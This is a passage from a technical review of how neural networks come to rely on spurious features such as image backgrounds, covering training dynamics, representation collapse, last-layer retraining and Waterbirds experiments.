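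Training begins with a very short phase, Ia, in which each unit's spurious weight comes to have the same sign as its outgoing weight. A unit supports the spurious rule only if these signs match, and at random initialisation they differ in about half of the units. In those units the spurious weight shrinks to zero and then grows with the opposite sign.

In phase Ib, both the spurious and the core weight grow geometrically, which means that each step adds an amount proportional to the current size. If η is the learning rate (the step size) and θ the size of the initial weights, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

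increase in the spurious weight ≈ η × (spurious weight + θ)

increase in the core weight ≤ η × (core weight + θ/√d).

The weights grow at rates of the same order, but the extra term at the end gives each one a head start. This term is about √d times smaller for the core weight, or about 100 times smaller with 10,000 entries.

The difference arises because the third entry correlates with the label by itself, so it affects the gradient of every unit from the first step. The first two entries help only when they decide whether a unit switches on, which requires the rest of the unit's input to be close to zero. That rarely happens when there are many noise entries. Neither feature holds the other back at this stage. Both compound at similar rates, but the feature based on the third entry starts much larger. By the end of the phase, the network's answer equals the third entry on almost every input.

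Phase II takes up most of the training. The network now has a margin of about m on majority examples and about −m on minority examples, as in the Waterbirds calculation. The spurious weight grows at a rate proportional to

1 − s − 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

This falls to zero as m approaches the balance point log((1 − s)/s). Meanwhile, the growth of the core weight slows far more, for two reasons that both get stronger as m increases. First, majority examples have large margins, so their weights in the gradient shrink roughly like e^(−m). Second, once the spurious weight is large, the third entry alone usually determines whether a unit switches on, so the first two entries have almost no effect.

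By the theorem, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group as d grows. The network reaches this state after roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent. With much smaller initial weights, the spurious feature still dominates after far more examples.

The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows. Real datasets have a fixed minority share, so this is an extreme case. Only phase II needs this assumption, so the spurious feature still gets its early lead when the minority share is constant. The theorem also covers a training run of a particular length, and it doesn't rule out the core feature catching up if training continued.

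### When the core feature catches up

When the minority share is constant, the minority examples eventually stop the spurious weight from growing. The network still misclassifies them, so they continue to contribute heavily to the gradient and provide a steady signal for learning the core feature.

LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate the consequences for a single idealised unit whose spurious weight has reached its balance point. The core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

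2s(1 − s) × log((1 − s)/s).

The first factor, 2s(1 − s), is the average weight of the examples, because a share 1 − s of them have weight s and the remaining share s have weight 1 − s. Without a spurious feature the average would start at 0.5, so the first factor is 4s(1 − s) times that value, the same reduction that Qiu and colleagues derived. The logarithm comes from the unit's outgoing weight, which the gradient passes through to reach the incoming weights.

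The table applies their formulas to a core weight that starts at 0.001. Time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Minority share | Balance point of the spurious margin | Growth rate of the core weight | Time until the core weight overtakes the spurious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.28 | 27 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.09 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 |

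After training reaches the balance point, the core weight needs more steps to overtake the spurious weight. At a learning rate of 0.05, it takes about 370 steps when the minority share is 10% and about 1,690 when it is 1%. The wait gets longer as the minority share falls, but it is infinite only if there are no minority examples.

The formula is unreliable for weak correlations. The growth rate peaks at a minority share of about 18% and falls to zero at 50%, even though there is no spurious correlation at that point to slow learning. This decline is an artefact of the idealisation, which ties the unit's outgoing weight to its spurious weight. If the spurious weight is zero, so is the outgoing weight, and the unit can't learn anything.

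Simulations of the full network, with inputs of 100 entries, broadly support this account. At large enough minority shares, several units began to learn XOR around step 500. The spurious weights rose and then fell, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. But each unit ended up with mainly one of the two features, and the spurious feature never disappeared completely. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a proof for the whole network at a constant minority share to future work. Their analysis covers only two-layer networks with Boolean inputs and one feature of each kind.

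### Experiments with Boolean features

Qiu and colleagues had observed much of this behaviour two years earlier, in experiments that also covered harder features than XOR. They used two families of functions, parities and staircases. A parity multiplies k entries together, so XOR is essentially a parity of two entries. Parities become exponentially harder to learn as k grows. A staircase takes the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Each term builds on the one before, so a network can learn a staircase step by step, and the difficulty grows much more slowly with the number of entries.

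In each experiment, the researchers used one function as the core feature and an easier one from the same family as the spurious feature. In the main experiments, they trained a network with 100 hidden units on a constant supply of new examples. They scored how well its answers matched the core feature on balanced data, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They also refitted the final layer on balanced data to probe which features the hidden layer represented.

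Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations both increased the time the network needed to reach a core score of 0.95. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning considerably. For parities, part of the reason is the size of the initial gradient, which shrinks by a factor of about √n with each additional entry, where n is the length of the input. The initial gradient for a parity of 4 entries is therefore about n³ times larger than for a parity of 10.

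The strength of the correlation had little effect on training time until the minority share fell to about 20%, after which training time rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues describe this as a threshold. But if the core feature learned at 4s(1 − s) of its normal speed throughout, where s is the minority share, training would take 1.2 times as long at a minority share of 30%, 1.6 times at 20%, 2.8 times at 10% and 25 times at 1%. Training time would also rise slowly at first and then steeply under this formula, so the results don't necessarily show a real threshold.

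The order in which the network learned the spurious and core features varied by task. With parities of 4 and 10 entries and a minority share of 10%, it clearly relied on the spurious feature alone early in training. With staircases of 7 and 14 entries and the same minority share, it learned both features at once. Methods that identify minority examples by a network's early mistakes require the spurious feature to be learned first, so they can fail when the network learns both together.

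The two features ended up in largely separate subnetworks. Units that learned the spurious feature early almost always kept it, while the core feature emerged in units that had not learned the spurious one. A four-layer network showed the same division, with core units in one layer relying mainly on core units in the layer below.

The evidence from image networks is weaker. Qiu and colleagues refitted the final layer of trained networks, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and each time counted the units that received a substantial weight.

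| Dataset | Units used for the core feature | Units used for the spurious feature | Units used for both | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 10 |

They take the small overlaps as a sign of separate subnetworks, but the counts don't show that training had separated the features. ResNet-50, the network they used, has 2,048 units in this layer. If the two sets of units were random and unrelated, they would overlap about as little, as the last column shows.

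Networks also retained the spurious feature after learning the core feature. When the correlation was high, the probe could still decode the spurious feature from the hidden layer after long training, even with regularisation. The spurious feature faded only when the correlation was weak, at a minority share of about 40%.

The loss function helps to explain why. Suppose the core part of a network contributes a margin of c to every example, and the spurious part adds m to majority examples and subtracts m from minority ones. If 10% of examples are in the minority, the loss is lowest at m = 2.20 when c is 0 and at m = 1.17 when c is 3. However large c becomes, the best m never falls below 1.10, half its value at c = 0. (Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero as c goes to infinity, but minimising their loss function gives this nonzero limit.) A network that has learned the core feature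 well therefore still gains a little from the spurious one.

### How permanent is the lock-in?

A spurious feature can permanently block the core feature if nothing in the training data contradicts it. Its margin then keeps growing without reaching a balance point, and the weight of every example keeps falling towards zero. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that follows the arrows makes no mistakes on the book's positions, so it has no error left to learn chess from.

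In a small experiment, Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, added coloured borders to photographs from ten classes and varied how often the colour matched the class. When it always matched, a small network scored 10.2% on photographs without borders, which is no better than chance. A few exceptions made a large difference: the network scored 58.5% when the colour matched 95% of the time, and 74.8% when it matched 80% of the time.

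Learning the spurious feature first appears only to delay learning the core feature if some examples break the spurious correlation and the supply of new data is unlimited. Qiu and colleagues' network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time.

With limited data, the delay can become permanent. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 examples of a difficult pair of staircase functions, the final core score was 0.76 without a spurious correlation and 0.56 at a minority share of 10%. On a harder version of MNIST-CIFAR, in which the core feature was cat or dog and the spurious one truck or car, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.375 at a minority share of 5%. On parity tasks with limited data, many runs never learned the core feature well, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights.

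Memorisation is a likely reason that learning the first feature holds back the others. In the Waterbirds calculation, half of the remaining signal for the bird's shape came from 240 minority images. If the network memorises these images, their margins become large and positive, and that half of the signal disappears. The images also stop counteracting the network's reliance on the background, so the background's margin can start growing again. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that their large classifiers failed on new minority images.

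*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem in transformers. Attention selects the relevant parts of the input, but the later part of a transformer layer can memorise training examples faster than attention can learn what to select. The paper proves that the gradient reaching attention is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. As memorisation drives the loss towards zero, attention therefore stops learning, unless the later part becomes sensitive enough to its input to offset the falling loss.

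Too little capacity could have the same effect as too little data. Qiu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, units that have learned the spurious feature stop receiving any gradient towards the core feature. They suggest that a small network might therefore never learn the core feature.

The training procedure also matters. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Adam learned the core feature in Qiu and colleagues' Boolean data better than plain stochastic gradient descent did. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can still take nearly full-sized steps. This would plausibly counteract starvation, but Adam didn't help with Pezeshki and colleagues' crescents or in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Spurious units may also be less stable than the Boolean experiments suggest.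 *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that a high learning rate can produce updates large enough to reset them, probably in response to misclassified minority examples.

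## Does the representation collapse, and are the other features lost?

Networks trained on biased data tend to concentrate their representations in fewer directions, but in most of the experiments below, the core feature is still in the representation and the final layer gives it too little weight. The clearest exception is when no training examples contradict the spurious feature and the core feature is much harder to learn.

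Part of the confusion comes from the word "collapse", which researchers use for several different things:

- A fall in effective rank means that the representations of a set of examples spread over fewer directions.
- Neural collapse means that all examples of a class converge on one point, which can accompany very good classification.
- Class collapse, in contrastive learning, means that subclasses within a class (fluffy and non-fluffy dogs, say) become indistinguishable.
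- Feature suppression, also in contrastive learning, means that an easy feature unrelated to the class keeps a network from learning a harder one that matters.

### How many directions does a representation use?

To compute effective rank, stack the representations of many examples as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get its share, p. Then

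effective rank = e^(−sum of p × ln p).

The exponent is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when all directions are equally strong. Four equal singular values each have a share of 0.25 and give an effective rank of 4. If the values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the largest has a share of 0.77 and the others have 0.077 each, so the effective rank is about 2.2. Ordinary rank, which counts the nonzero singular values, is 4 in both cases.

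Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, measured how effective rank changes with the strength of a spurious correlation. In one of their datasets, Colour-MNIST, the background colour of a handwritten digit usually indicates which digit it is. In the other, Corrupted CIFAR-10, the type of image corruption usually indicates the object. As the minority share fell, so did the effective rank of a simple convolutional network's representation of Colour-MNIST. A ResNet-18 and a vision transformer showed a similar decline on Corrupted CIFAR-10. (Park and colleagues leave out the exponential, so on their scale the two examples above would score 1.39 and 0.79. The order stays the same.)

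The decline comes from the smaller singular values. The researchers compared a network trained on biased Colour-MNIST with one trained on randomly coloured digits, dividing each network's singular values by its largest one. The top few values were at least as large in the biased network as in the other, but the rest fell off much faster. The biased network therefore still used many directions, with very little variation along most of them. With a minority share of 1%, the numbers in its representation also formed blocks whose members tended to rise and fall together.

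This is a correlation between bias and rank, so Park and colleagues also forced the rank down to test its effect. They added a term to the training loss that rewards correlation between every pair of numbers in the representation. If all the correlations were perfect, the representations would vary along a single direction. As they increased the weight of this term, accuracy on minority examples dropped sharply, while accuracy on majority examples stayed fairly stable. They used this effect to find minority examples in the training data.

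In a variant with two spurious features, the network forced to low rank relied on the weaker feature as well as the stronger one. The colour of the left half of the background predicted the digit 99% of the time, and the colour of the right half 95% of the time. When only the right-hand colour disagreed with the digit, a network trained in the standard way was still 96.6% accurate, so it hardly depended on that colour. The network forced to low rank was only 41.6% accurate on the same test.

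The researchers then tested whether the digit was still in the representation. They froze three networks, trained a decoder for each, and used it to redraw minority images from the representation alone. One network was trained on randomly coloured digits, one on biased data with a minority share of 5%, and one on the same biased data while forced to have low rank. For the ordinary biased network, the decoder reproduced both the digit and the colour well. For the low-rank network, the digit came out blurred and often turned into the digit that usually has that colour.

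The reconstructions are a visual check on a few random images, so they can't show how much of the digit's information was missing. But they do distinguish a drop in rank from the loss of the digit, which a measure of rank alone can't do. Ordinary biased training lowered the effective rank but left the digit recoverable. The digit was lost only when training included an additional push towards low rank.

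Park and colleagues report that raising the rank didn't remove the bias either. They did this in SimCLR, a contrastive method, by making the dimensions of the representation less correlated.

### Why low rank can be harmless

A network's representation can have a very low effective rank because the network has learned its task well. In neural collapse, which can occur late in training, the examples of each class converge on a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. Once the overall average is subtracted, this arrangement needs only nine directions for ten classes and one for two classes.

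Two hypothetical networks trained on Waterbirds could both have an effective rank of 1, yet one could have a worst-group accuracy of 100% and the other zero. The first maps every waterbird to one point and every landbird to another, whatever the background. The second maps every image with a water background to one point and every image with a land background to another, whatever the bird. A third network that represented both bird and background would have a higher rank than either.

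Biased data can interfere with neural collapse. If a network learns the shortcut early in training, it arranges examples partly by the spurious feature, and the majority and minority examples of a class stay apart. This arrangement is hard to reverse later in training.

In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional network on digits in five classes and five colours, varying how often the colour matched the class. They measured this kind of separation as the average distance between the representations of examples with the same class but different colours. As the colour matched the class more often, this distance grew and worst-group accuracy dropped. The representation also carried more information about the colour and less about the class.

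They proved that the distance limits how badly the worst group can do. Within a class, and leaving out a term for sampling error,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ constant × largest average distance between groups.

The constant includes the size of the final layer's weights. The bound guarantees a small gap when the distance is small, but the gap can also be small when the distance is large. If the final layer gives no weight to the direction that separates the groups, their distance along it has no effect on the answers.

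Variance, the spread of the representations along a direction, can be similarly misleading as a measure of how much a feature matters. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to report two independent features of its input, one linear and easy, the other highly nonlinear and hard. The network computed both perfectly on new examples, yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last representation before the output and the hard one for only around 5%.

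As a result, a standard plot of the main directions of variation shows clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. The network that computed both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from networks trained only on the hard one.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since features that a network learns first tend to take up more variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in more than one way. XOR, for example, allows several sets of intermediate boundaries, and a network that mixes them spreads the feature over many directions, with little variance in any one. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases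 in transformers and convolutional networks, and under various optimisers and forms of regularisation.

Effective rank also depends on how variance is spread across directions. As an invented example, suppose a representation has two directions, one for each feature, which carry 95% and 5% of the variance. Its effective rank is 1.6, even if a probe can read both features perfectly. A low effective rank therefore can't show that a feature is missing. Testing for that requires trying to read the feature from the representation.

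### Refitting the last layer

The main evidence that core features often survive comes from Kirichenko and colleagues. In their first test, they trained a ResNet-50 on versions of the Waterbirds dataset with different shares of minority-group images, then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

| Minority share in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
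|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 0% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Without the misleading background, the biased networks recognised the birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. The score for a complete image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that the network processed the two fairly independently and added the results at the end. Qiu and colleagues similarly found largely separate subnetworks in their Boolean experiments.

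If the final layer is where the background outweighs the bird, then changing that layer should be enough. Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the biased data. This step needs no information about groups.
2. Take a smaller dataset with known groups, and balance it by keeping every example from the smallest group and an equal number, drawn at random, from each of the others.
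3. Run these examples through the network and record their representations, rescaled so that each number has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
4. Discard the final layer and fit a new linear classifier to the recorded representations, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

In the main experiments, the balanced data came from the validation set. The researchers used half of it to choose the strength of the penalty, then refitted on all of it. MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, has six groups, the smallest with 613 validation examples, so each balanced subset contains 3,678 examples, less than 2% of the size of the training set. The method therefore needs relatively few examples with group labels, but somebody has to know what the spurious feature is and label it.

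The researchers tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets. One of the text datasets, CivilComments, consists of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
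| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Worst-group accuracy rose on all four, to roughly the level other researchers had reached by training the entire network with a group label for every example. Average accuracy fell somewhat, as expected when the average is weighted towards the majority groups.

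To check whether the small balanced dataset had itself taught the network the core feature, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds data. Worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained the last layer alone. The balanced data was far too small to teach a network to recognise birds, so that ability must already have been in the representation.

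The usefulness of the representation also varied less with training settings than the network's own accuracy did. Across eight combinations of settings on Waterbirds, the original network's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while after last-layer retraining it ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%. A network with very poor worst-group accuracy can therefore have a representation nearly as useful as a much better network's.

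The method also worked on networks that had never seen a minority example. The researchers removed the minority groups from the training data, trained the network on the rest, and then used the removed examples to help refit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. Training the network on the minority examples and then reusing them for the refit gave only 80.7% on CelebA. A likely reason is that the network memorises the minority examples it trains on, so their representations may contain information that identifies those particular images and is useless for new ones.

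### How much comes from pretraining?

These networks didn't start from scratch. The image networks had already learned from ImageNet, and the text networks from books and Wikipedia. Much of what they knew about core features could therefore predate the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues ran their method with and without each stage of training:

| Training before the last layer was refitted | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
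|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased data | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Biased data only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, pretraining accounts for most of the result. A pretrained network that had never trained on the biased images did nearly as well as one that had, while a network trained only on those images did badly. The Waterbirds results are therefore mainly evidence that training on biased data preserves an existing ability to recognise birds, and much weaker evidence about whether a network could acquire that ability from biased data. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which is very little for learning to recognise birds from scratch.

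CelebA provides better evidence that networks learn core features from biased data. The worst-group accuracy of a network trained only on CelebA rose from 39.8% to 85.0%, close to the result with pretraining. But hair colour is probably easy to extract, so this doesn't show that a network would learn a difficult core feature equally well.

Refitting the last layer also has limits when the representation favours the wrong feature. On images whose shape and texture match different objects, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 21.4% by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on images with the original textures removed, and the figure rose to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%. The original representation evidently contained some usable shape information, but most of the possible improvement required a different representation.

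### When nothing contradicts the shortcut

The case for surviving features is weakest when the spurious correlation is perfect. Kirichenko and colleagues studied this with coloured digits much like Zhang and colleagues', and with no pretraining. They report worst-group accuracy before and after refitting the last layer:

| Minority share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
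| 5% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 0% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

When colour and class were uncorrelated, standard training reached 94.5%. At a minority share of 5%, the refitted network came within three points of this, so the information about the digit, which Zhang and colleagues saw decline, was still largely sufficient to identify it. At 0.5% and below, the gap was much larger. But even when a network got every example in its worst group wrong, a linear classifier could usually recover the digit from its representation.

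A representation can be useful for a feature that the network had no reason to learn. For example, an edge detector that helps with one kind of picture often helps with another. So even if a network trained with no minority examples has a representation that is useful for the core feature, it may not have learned that feature.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this with stacked images like those in MNIST-CIFAR. The upper half always showed a zero or a one, which served as the spurious feature. The lower half showed the core feature, which was one of two other digits, one of two kinds of clothing, or a car or truck. As a control, they trained networks on the upper half alone and then refitted the last layer to classify the lower half.

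| Core feature in the lower half | Accuracy with a network trained on the upper half only | Accuracy after training on both halves, perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (7 or 9) | 92.5% | About 99% |
| Clothing (coat or dress) | 92.1% | Comparable to the control |
| Vehicles (car or truck) | 61.4% | Comparable to the control |

Training on both halves clearly helped only for the digits. The researchers conclude that the networks still represented information about the core feature, even in the most difficult cases. Their control suggests otherwise for cars and trucks, because a network that saw the vehicles throughout training was about as useful for recognising them as one that never saw them.

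When the minority share was 1%, however, the core feature was readable with high accuracy on all three datasets, nearly as well as from a network trained on the lower half alone. This fits the training dynamics described earlier, in which a few exceptions keep supplying a learning signal for the core feature. It also explains why Shah and colleagues found networks that completely ignored the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR, where the correlation was perfect. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports the same pattern in a repeat of that experiment.

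The spectral reanalysis of MNIST-CIFAR in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) examines the singular values of a network's weights, whereas Park and colleagues examined those of its representations. Yunis trained a four-layer network to convergence and found the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix. He then trained a new network, removing those directions from every update so that it had to solve the task without them. He repeated this for many rounds, blocking three more directions per matrix each time.

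In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer clearly detected digits and carried little signal from the photograph. When Yunis swapped the digits in the test images, the error rate rose to nearly 100%, and swapping the photographs made no difference. The next few networks used finer and finer details of the digits. The networks began to use the photographs only in later rounds, when most of the digit's signal was blocked. Swapping the photographs then produced error rates above 70%.

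So the photograph contains information that this kind of network can learn, but networks trained in the ordinary way show little sign of having learned it. Yunis also trained probes on the middle layers, combining five networks at a time. The probes told cars from trucks with an accuracy of 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds. The difference is about as large as the uncertainty reported for the late rounds (3.9 points), so it is weak evidence that the representations improved. The early-round accuracy is also not much above the 61.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from networks that never saw a vehicle, although their networks were of a different type.

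Blocking directions didn't help in larger networks. Yunis trained groups of networks on small ImageNet pictures and tested how well a linear classifier could use each group's combined representations to classify images from a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 30.4% with blocked directions and 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. He suspects that the networks encoded the same information in other directions. If so, a network can use more directions without learning more features.

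### Features that disappear during training

In the examples so far, the network either represented the core feature or had never learned it. In contrastive learning, a network can learn a feature and then lose it.

Contrastive learning trains a representation directly, by comparing examples. In the unsupervised version, the network sees altered copies of the same image, such as different crops, and learns to give them similar representations while keeping different images apart. The supervised version treats any two images of the same class as a matching pair. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, analyse a loss of this form:

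loss = −2 × average similarity of matching pairs + average squared similarity of arbitrary pairs,

where similarity is the dot product of two representations.

The analysis uses a linear model and artificial data in which each example has a class, a subclass and an irrelevant feature. For example, a dog (class) could be fluffy (subclass) and stand on grass (irrelevant feature). All combinations are equally common, so there is no spurious correlation. In this analysis, class collapse means that no linear classifier can predict the subclass from the representation better than chance.

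To minimise the supervised loss, a model has to map all training examples of a class to the same point, but it can still map new examples to different points. The model can encode fluffiness and cancel its effect on each training image's representation using the random noise in that image. New images have different noise, so the cancellation fails and their representations vary with fluffiness. Xue and colleagues proved that such a solution exists and that a linear classifier can recover the subclass from its representations almost perfectly.

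However, the cancellation requires larger weights. They also proved that the loss-minimising solution with the smallest weights ignores the subclass entirely. This resembles Sagawa and colleagues' account of memorisation, in which training also favours the solution with the smallest weights.

In the simulation, gradient descent first learned both the class and the subclass. After 45 passes through the data, the four combinations of class and subclass formed clearly separate clusters. With further training, the two clusters within each class merged. A probe for the subclass would therefore have succeeded early in training but failed at the end.

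Feature suppression affects the unsupervised version. The solution with the smallest weights drops class-relevant features if the representation has too few dimensions to hold every feature. Even with enough room, it can drop them if the altered copies preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. For instance, random crops of a photograph might nearly always include some grass but often miss the dog. Xue and colleagues suggest larger representations and better alterations as remedies. They also prove that, in their model, combining the supervised and unsupervised losses avoids both problems, again for the solution with the smallest weights.

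The proofs cover only linear models, though both effects also appeared in deep networks. The results don't transfer directly to standard training on biased data, because the loss is different and the spurious feature does predict the label. But they are a reason not to assume that a network's representation will keep a feature it has learned.

### Collapse across the training stages of language models

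Language models go through many stages of training, and each could narrow the representation further. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers typically train the model to follow instructions, then train it in specialised skills and safety. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked effective rank through such a sequence, mostly in small models, in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*. After each stage, they also trained the model briefly on a new task to see how well it could still learn.

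For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, they report:

| Stage | Score on the trained skills | Effective rank (share of maximum) | Score on the later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.2 | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| Code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 70.1 | 0.58 | 60.7 |

The model got better at what it was trained on, but its effective rank fell and it became harder to teach something new. A short additional stage of training on general instructions raised the effective rank to 0.64 and the score on the later task to 65.2.

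These ranks aren't comparable with those of Park and colleagues. Liu and colleagues use the variance along each direction, which is proportional to the square of the singular value, and divide the result by the number of dimensions. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 would give 0.29 by their measure, because squaring gives the largest value much more weight.

The study doesn't measure reliance on spurious features, so it can't show that the later stages made the model more dependent on shortcuts. It also doesn't establish that falling rank caused the poorer learning, because both changed steadily during training, as many other properties of the model presumably did. The additional stage is a somewhat better test, since it partly reversed both trends, but general instructions could help with a new task for reasons unrelated to rank.

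Liu and colleagues also provide too little documentation for readers to rely much on their numbers. They describe their training data only by type, such as mathematics or code, and don't identify the later task. Their tables give no error ranges. They write that the score on the trained skills improved at every stage, but their table shows a small drop after the code stage. Much of the paper describes which comparisons would support its claims, with far less detail about the runs themselves. The decline in rank across stages is plausible, but it needs a better-documented replication.

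## How do image classifiers come to depend on the background?

An image classifier comes to depend on the background when most of its training photographs show each kind of object in the same kind of place. The background then predicts the label, and a network can extract it easily because it fills much of the image. The network usually learns something about the object too, and it uses both to predict the label. It misclassifies an image when the background suggests a different label from the object and has more influence on the prediction.

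Researchers have found that image classifiers can depend on the background in both staged datasets and ordinary photographs. In chest X-rays, classifiers can also depend on the hospital where the image was taken. Broader training data helps with some tasks, but models trained on billions of web images still misclassify many birds in unexpected surroundings.

### The husky and the wolf

The best-known example is a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. The researchers biased it on purpose, which retellings often leave out. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They fitted a linear classifier to the output of an early layer of Inception, a pretrained image network from Google. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if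 there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

The classifier could hardly have learned to use anything but the snow, because snow predicted the correct label in every training image. Early layers also mostly detect simple local patterns, such as edges and patches of colour, which are a poor basis for telling two similar animals apart. The example illustrates a background classifier well, but it isn't evidence of how often networks come to rely on the background by accident.

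Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After the researchers highlighted the parts of each picture that had contributed most to the answer, only three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. No comparison group saw the same answers again without highlighting, so some of the change may have had another cause.

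### Standard training on Waterbirds

Waterbirds is also artificially constructed, but in 5% of its training images the bird does not match the background, so a network can reduce its training loss by learning to recognise the bird. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on it under several settings, always minimising the average loss. The last row shows the background-only rule for comparison.

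| Setting | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short training | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Default settings, trained to convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Best settings on the validation data | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Background-only rule | 95.0% | 0% |

These averages weight each group by its share of the training set, so the default network must have classified at least 97% of the majority images correctly to average 97.3%. In its worst group, where the background does not match the bird, it classified 60.0% correctly.

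The network that trained only briefly scored almost the same as the background-only rule. A network that always answered "landbird" would also get one group completely wrong, but its average accuracy would be only 76.8%. The match with the background-only rule fits the earlier account, in which the network learns the background first and the exceptions keep providing a signal to use the bird. With more training, accuracy on the worst group improved a great deal.

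But part of that improvement was memorisation. The default network classified every training image correctly, including all 240 exceptions, but misclassified 40% of new images from its worst group. The strong penalty on large weights prevented the network from fitting every training image, and it misclassified many of the exceptions. Its accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7% even in training. Average accuracy hardly reflects these differences, since it varied by less than four points across the settings while worst-group accuracy varied by 57.

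Kirichenko and colleagues later got a better result with a pretrained ResNet-50, reporting 74.9% accuracy on the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) reported the same figure, also with a pretrained ResNet-50, in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. They used accuracy on the validation images to decide when to stop training, which probably favours networks that handle the minority groups well, because the backgrounds in the validation set are balanced. When they left the minority groups out of the training data, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%.

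### Removing the bird or the background

Low worst-group accuracy doesn't by itself prove that a classifier relies on the background, since the birds in that group could just be harder to recognise. One way to test this is to hide part of the image, as *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) does with 1,000 Waterbirds test images.

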